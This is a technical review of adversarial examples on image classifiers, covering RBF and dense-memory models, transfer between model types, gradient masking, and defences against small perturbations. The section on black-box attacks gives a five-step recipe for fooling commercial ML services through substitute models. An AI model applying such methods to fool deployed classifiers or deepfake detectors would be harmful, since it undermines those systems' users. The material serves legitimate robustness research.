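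Changing each of 784 pixels by 0.25 moves an image a distance of 0.25 × √784 = 7. If a digit starts 5 from its centre and FGSM moves it straight away, the distance becomes 12 and the response of a unit with σ = 5 falls from 61% to 6%. This move does not itself raise the response of another class, so the wrong class may win with a tiny probability. The network's 1.2% confidence also rules out softmax, which always gives the top class among ten at least 10%, so the figure is not directly comparable with the maxout network's 97.6%.

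FGSM raises the loss but does not optimize for a confident mistake. To cause one, an attacker would have to move the image towards another class's centre, and a step of length 7 may be long enough. In lecture slides, Goodfellow (2016) showed that a change of length 3.96 can turn an input into a real example of another class, or into rubbish. Such an image might no longer count as adversarial, since a person might agree with the new label.

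The low confidence involves a trade-off, which Goodfellow and colleagues describe in terms of precision (the share of a unit's positive responses that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that it detects). A linear unit responds to everything in a certain direction, so it has high recall but responds too strongly to unfamiliar inputs. An RBF unit has high precision and low recall. With σ = 5, its response drops below 50% at a distance of 5.9 from its centre, so the rule that rejects noise would also reject any genuine digit further out than that. Using more centres helps. LeCun et al. had built an RBF network with 100 units per digit and a linear output layer, which had an error rate of 3.6% on MNIST, well below the 12% of their linear classifier.

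Adding layers might have improved the recall of RBF units, as it does for linear units. Goodfellow and colleagues tried several deep models with quadratic units, including deep RBF networks, but every one that resisted adversarial perturbation had a high error rate even on its training data. This may be because an RBF unit's response is nearly flat far from its center. The slope of the example unit is about two million times smaller at a distance of 29 than at a distance of 5, so training gets almost no signal about which way to move. This flatness can also make an RBF network look safer than it is, a problem known as gradient masking, because FGSM needs a usable gradient too.

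Even if an RBF network worked well, low confidence would only partly solve the problem of adversarial examples. Goodfellow argued in the post for general readers that refusing to classify an adversarial example is better than misclassifying it but "not a satisfying solution". People can classify these inputs correctly, and a spammer gains something from every message that a filter refuses to classify. Refusal is the right answer for rubbish inputs, so an RBF network's fading response solves that problem in principle.

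### Deep RBF networks and stored prototypes

Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018), in *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*, avoided the training problem by using RBF units only at the output, as LeNet-5 had done. An ordinary convolutional network computes ten features, and the output units measure how far these are from each class. Training reduces the distance to the right class and pushes the wrong classes beyond a fixed margin. Because the loss uses the distance itself, without the exponential, its slope does not vanish far from the centre. The network rejects an input if the nearest class is too far away.

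Without rejection, the best deep RBF network classified 99.2% of MNIST test digits correctly, compared with 99.1% for an ordinary network with the same convolutional layers. The researchers then set the rejection distance so that accuracy fell to 98% or 95%, and attacked 100 digits, targeting all nine wrong classes for each. FGSM succeeded for an average of 1.8 target classes per digit on the ordinary network and 0.8 on the deep RBF network at 98% accuracy. Adding noise to the training images and accepting 95% accuracy lowered the RBF network's average to 0.15.

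Other attacks did better. An iterative version of FGSM, which takes many small steps, reached 3.9 target classes per digit on the deep RBF network trained without noise, compared with 1.0 on the ordinary network, though it needed changes over three times as large. Noise training and the stricter rejection distance cut the figure to 0.03. The optimiser from the 2013 paper fooled all the networks, but on deep RBF networks at 98% accuracy it needed average changes about one and a half times as large. It could also turn valid noise into an accepted digit, with an average change per pixel of 0.089 on the noise-trained deep RBF network and 0.010 on the noise-trained ordinary one.

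Transfer rates differed sharply by direction. Of the FGSM examples made on an ordinary network, 24% fooled the deep RBF network trained without noise and 4% fooled the one trained with it. Both RBF networks had 98% accuracy. In the other direction, up to 87% of the examples made on noise-trained deep RBF networks fooled ordinary ones. The 87% comes from only about 15 successful examples, whose average change of 0.5 per pixel was twice the usual limit, so the high rate is not surprising. Habib Zadeh and colleagues tested only MNIST and left CIFAR-10 and ImageNet to future work.

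Krotov and Hopfield (2017), in *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, achieved a similar local response without measuring distances. Their model compares an image with 2,000 learned patterns and raises each positive match score to a power n before adding up the results. If one pattern matches with a score of 1 and another with 0.8, the better match counts about 1.6 times as much when n = 2 and about 800 times as much when n = 30. When n is low, many patterns contribute, each capturing a feature that several digits share. As n increases, the best-matching pattern comes to determine the result almost entirely, and the learned patterns look more like whole digits.

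The researchers started from noise and changed it until the model classified it as a chosen digit with high confidence. The results were speckled rubbish with n = 2 or 3, but readable digits with n = 20 or 30. At these higher values, the procedure that produces fooling images for other models produced real examples of the class. The error rate on ordinary test digits stayed between 1.4% and 1.8%.

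The n = 30 model also correctly classified 97% of the adversarial examples made on the low-power models. But Krotov and Hopfield had moved these images only one small step past the source model's decision boundary, and larger perturbations generally transfer better. Examples made on the n = 30 model fooled the low-power models, but many looked like a blend of two digits, which a person might misread too.

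These results also come from MNIST alone. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026), which revisits the model, cautions that the model's robustness does not automatically carry over to other networks that use high powers.

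## Black-box attacks built on transfer, 2016 to 2026

Transfer matters for security because attackers rarely have access to the parameters of the model they want to fool. In the post for general readers, Goodfellow lists it as a myth that they need such access. An attacker can train another model for the same task, make adversarial examples on it and send them to the target. Researchers call this a black-box attack when the attacker sees the target's outputs but not its parameters or training data. (Goodfellow also applied the idea to people: if human brains made the same mistakes as these models, adversarial examples would be optical illusions for us.)

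The attacker still needs labelled data to train the other model, and a large labelled dataset is expensive. In February 2016, *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, by Papernot, Jha and colleagues including Goodfellow, showed how to do without one. The attacker generates most of the training inputs and uses the target's predictions as the labels.

### Learning from the target's answers

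The attacker can submit any input and see which class the target assigns to it, but not the probabilities. The attack then has five steps:

1. Collect a small seed set, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Submit the images to the target and record its labels.
3. Train a substitute model on the labelled images.
4. Move each image a small step in the direction in which the substitute's output for that label changes fastest. Get the target's labels for the new images, add them to the set and retrain the substitute. Repeat this a few times.
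5. Apply FGSM to the substitute and submit the resulting images to the target.

The fourth step keeps the number of queries manageable by choosing inputs where the substitute's answer is changing, which are the most informative about the target's decision boundaries. Papernot and colleagues also tried querying the target with random noise, but the substitutes learned nothing useful from it, probably because noise does not resemble the target's training data.

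"Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning" tested its attack on MetaMind, a company that automatically trained neural networks on customers' data. The researchers uploaded 50,000 MNIST images and, 36 hours later, had access to a digit classifier with 94.97% accuracy, without knowing its design or parameters. They trained one substitute model from 150 MNIST test images and another from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. The substitutes were only 81.20% and 67.00% accurate, but at ε = 0.3 MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples made on the first and 78.72% of those made on the second.

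A substitute that gets a third of ordinary digits wrong can still be a good source of adversarial examples. It only has to respond to changes in the image in roughly the same way as the target, which is easier if the decision boundaries of different models lie close together, as Tramèr and colleagues later found they do. Similarly, in a test on traffic signs against a target the researchers had trained themselves, adversarial examples from a substitute with 60% accuracy transferred about as well as, or better than, those from two substitutes with 71%.

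Papernot and colleagues also compared the signs of the substitute's and target's loss gradients, since FGSM uses only the signs. On MNIST, a statistical test firmly rejected independence between the two sets of signs. The signs agreed most often near the centre of the image, where the digit is, and agreement grew as the substitute trained. This result is closer to the 2014 account than the nearly perpendicular gradients that Liu and colleagues found on ImageNet. However, the test shows only that the signs are related, not how strongly. The substitute with the lowest test score, which had the same design as the target, produced the examples that transferred best.

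### Amazon and Google

In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (May 2016), Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow ran the attack on models that Amazon's and Google's machine learning services had trained on MNIST. Both models classified about 92% of test digits correctly. The researchers started from 100 images and doubled the set either three times, which took 800 queries, or six times, which took 6,400. They compared two kinds of substitute, a neural network and logistic regression (the same model as softmax regression when there are ten classes). The table gives the share of adversarial examples that each service misclassified at ε = 0.3.

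| Substitute | Queries | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 800 | 96.19% | 88.94% |
| Neural network | 800 | 87.44% | 84.50% |
| Logistic regression | 6,400 | 96.43% | 92.05% |
| Neural network | 6,400 | 96.78% | 97.17% |

With 800 queries, the linear substitute did better on both services. This fits the 2014 account, in which different models trained for the same task resemble one linear classifier. If so, an attacker needs only a rough copy of that classifier's weights, which a linear model can learn from little data. In the earlier worked example, a digit with a lead of 5 changes class at ε = 0.3 if the substitute has the right sign on just over 71% of the pixels.

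The Amazon result is weak evidence that other kinds of model behave linearly, though, because Amazon's model was a logistic regression, according to its documentation. The attack therefore transferred examples from one linear model to another. Google did not disclose its method, which the researchers suspected was also shallow.

The setting was also easy for the attacker. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so strokes and background are still easy to tell apart after a change of 0.3. Rounding every pixel to the nearer of 0 and 1 would undo most of the perturbation. The same change would badly damage a photograph, which has meaningful values in between. Transfer also depends heavily on ε. On a digit classifier that Papernot and colleagues trained themselves, 22% of the examples transferred at ε = 0.25 and 85% at ε = 0.5.

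### Five kinds of model

The May 2016 paper also measured transfer, without any queries, between five kinds of model: neural networks, logistic regression, linear support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. A linear support vector machine places a flat boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. A decision tree compares one pixel at a time with a threshold, and a nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the most similar training image.

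Papernot and colleagues first trained five models of each kind on five separate sets of 10,000 digits. Adversarial examples made on one logistic regression fooled the others more than 94% of the time. This is good evidence for the 2014 claim that a linear classifier learns roughly the same weights from any part of the data, and a more direct test of it than the 2014 experiment. The rate between neural networks was at least 49%, so they shared many errors too, but the linear argument applies less well to them. Transfer within the other three kinds was generally weaker.

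To test transfer between different kinds of model, Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot trained one model of each kind on the same 50,000 digits. In the table below, each row is the model on which they made the adversarial examples, and each column is the model they tried to fool. The full set of figures also appears in their 2018 article, *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*.

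| Source | Neural network | Logistic regression | Support vector machine | Decision tree | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 38.27% | 23.02% | 64.32% | 79.31% | 8.36% |
| Logistic regression | 6.31% | 91.64% | 91.43% | 87.42% | 11.29% |
| Support vector machine | 2.51% | 36.56% | 100.00% | 80.03% | 5.19% |
| Decision tree | 0.82% | 12.22% | 8.85% | 89.29% | 3.31% |
| Nearest neighbour | 11.75% | 42.89% | 82.16% | 82.95% | 41.65% |

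The linear view predicts that examples made on logistic regression will fool a linear support vector machine, and 91.43% of them did. It does not predict the neural network's results. If the network resembled a linear classifier trained on the same data, examples made on logistic regression should have fooled it often, but only 6.31% did. The researchers reported error rates of 0.82% to 38.27% for the network, with the highest on examples made on the network itself. At ε = 0.25, FGSM did not work very well on this network even with full access to it, whereas it had fooled the 2014 maxout network most of the time.

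Decision trees are harder to explain with the linear view. They compute no weighted sum and have no gradient, yet they were the easiest models to fool. This is probably because each answer depends on a short series of single-pixel tests, and changing every pixel by 0.25 can flip the results of several tests. Random noise of the same size might have a similar effect, but the researchers did not report a comparison with noise. The 2016 text says the trees were fooled at rates of 47.20% to 89.29%, although the lowest figure in the table is 79.31%.

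The decision tree's row is not comparable with the others because its adversarial examples changed the input much less, by an average total of 1.05%, compared with 11.5% for the other sources. An attack on a tree changes only the few pixels that lead to a different branch. Such small changes would rarely fool another model, whatever the reason for transfer, and they account for the neural network's lowest figure, 0.82%.

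Having all five models vote on the class offered limited protection, because examples made on logistic regression still fooled the majority 44.14% of the time.

### Gradient masking

Nearest-neighbour classifiers have no useful gradient either, since a small change to an image usually leaves the same training image closest. The researchers attacked one by calculating gradients on a smoothed version, in which every training image contributes to the prediction and closer ones count more. Adversarial examples made with these gradients fooled the original classifier 41.65% of the time, so the lack of a useful gradient had made its errors harder to find but had not removed them.

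Papernot and colleagues use the term "gradient masking" for a defence that hides or flattens the gradients an attacker would use but leaves the model's errors in place. Transfer exposes gradient masking because a substitute model learns where the target's answers change but does not inherit the defence. Its gradients are ordinary, so an attacker can follow them to errors that the target's own gradients conceal. An attacker with full access to a model should do at least as well as one without it, so a model that is easier to fool through a substitute than directly is probably masking its gradients.

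They ran this test on two adversarially trained MNIST networks, one trained on FGSM examples with ε = 0.15 and the other on examples with ε = 0.3.

| ε in training | ε in attack | Fooled directly | Fooled through a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

The network trained at 0.15 looked fairly safe from a direct attack at 0.3, but examples made on the substitute fooled it almost four times as often. The network trained at 0.3 resisted both attacks at 0.3. At 0.4 the direct attack worked better than the substitute attack, as expected when gradients are informative. Papernot and colleagues concluded that making a model robust only to very small changes is a form of gradient masking, and that defenders should train against larger ones. The 2014 paper contained a faint sign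 of this, since examples made on an ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained network slightly more often than examples made on that network itself.

Defensive distillation also failed to stop transferred attacks. This defence trains one network to reproduce the probabilities of another, which flattens the gradients around the training images. FGSM mostly failed when applied directly to the distilled network, but FGSM examples made on a substitute model succeeded at every strength of distillation the researchers tried.

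Passing the test does not prove that a model is safe, because the table covers only single-step attacks. In their 2018 article, Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot wrote that slower attacks that search over many steps could also break both defences. They expected that guarantees would have to come from mathematical verification, since testing cannot show that it has found every failure.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

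Adversarial training remains the leading defence, but it has a side effect on other models. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 ImageNet classifiers and compared them with ordinary versions of the same designs. They made adversarial examples on four small networks of each type and tested them on eight larger networks of each type, with ε = 16/255 (about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1).

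Ordinary targets averaged 32.88% accuracy on adversarial examples made on ordinary networks, and adversarially trained targets averaged 48.09%. When the examples were made on adversarially trained networks, the averages fell to 26.58% for ordinary targets and 13.16% for adversarially trained ones. Adversarially trained targets therefore had both the highest average accuracy, on examples from ordinary networks, and the lowest, on examples from one another.

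Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained networks rely on features that many models share. In a picture of an ostrich, the adversarially trained network responded mainly to the head, body and legs, while the ordinary network responded mainly to feathers and background. This would fit Ilyas and colleagues' account, but a few example images are weak evidence.

The defended networks behind the 13.16% figure had trained against changes of 2/255, an eighth of the size used in the attack, and classified only 50% to 72% of unaltered photographs correctly. The result shows that a defended network can be a strong source for attacks much larger than those the targets had trained to resist, but not that adversarial training fails against changes of the size it was designed for.

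The choice of source matters just as much for deepfake detectors, which classify images of faces as authentic or manipulated. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 detectors, one for each combination of six backbones (network designs), two kinds of pretraining (earlier training to recognise either objects or faces) and five sets of training images. They changed each pixel of 2,000 manipulated images by at most 8/255 to make a source detector classify them as authentic.

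Both attack methods succeeded more than 99% of the time with full access to the detector. On a different detector, the average success rate fell to 7.21% for AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, and to 19.52% for an attack designed to work even when the image is slightly rotated, shifted or rescaled. The next table shows how many percentage points the transfer success rate rose when the source and target shared a property and their other measured properties were held fixed.

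| Shared by source and target | AutoAttack | Attack designed for altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Training images | 3.19 | 19.03 |

Sharing training images hardly helped under AutoAttack, where the backbone mattered most. It should have helped a great deal with either attack if models agreed simply because the same data gave them nearly the same linear weights. The results fit better with the analysis in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), which keeps a linear approximation of the loss but lets the alignment between models vary from pair to pair. Pretraining is also a form of shared data, and its effect persisted after later training on deepfakes. A detector built on a public pretrained network may therefore share weaknesses with any other model built on the same network.

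Low average transfer can make a detector look safer than it is. Mamede and colleagues also counted an image as a success if either attack, run on any permitted source, produced a version that fooled the target. The average success rate was 64.48%, even though they excluded sources that had the target's backbone or had trained on all of the target's manipulated images. Some of the remaining sources still shared the target's pretraining. The figure is an upper limit for this pool of sources, because an attacker who cannot see the detector's outputs would not know which version to use.
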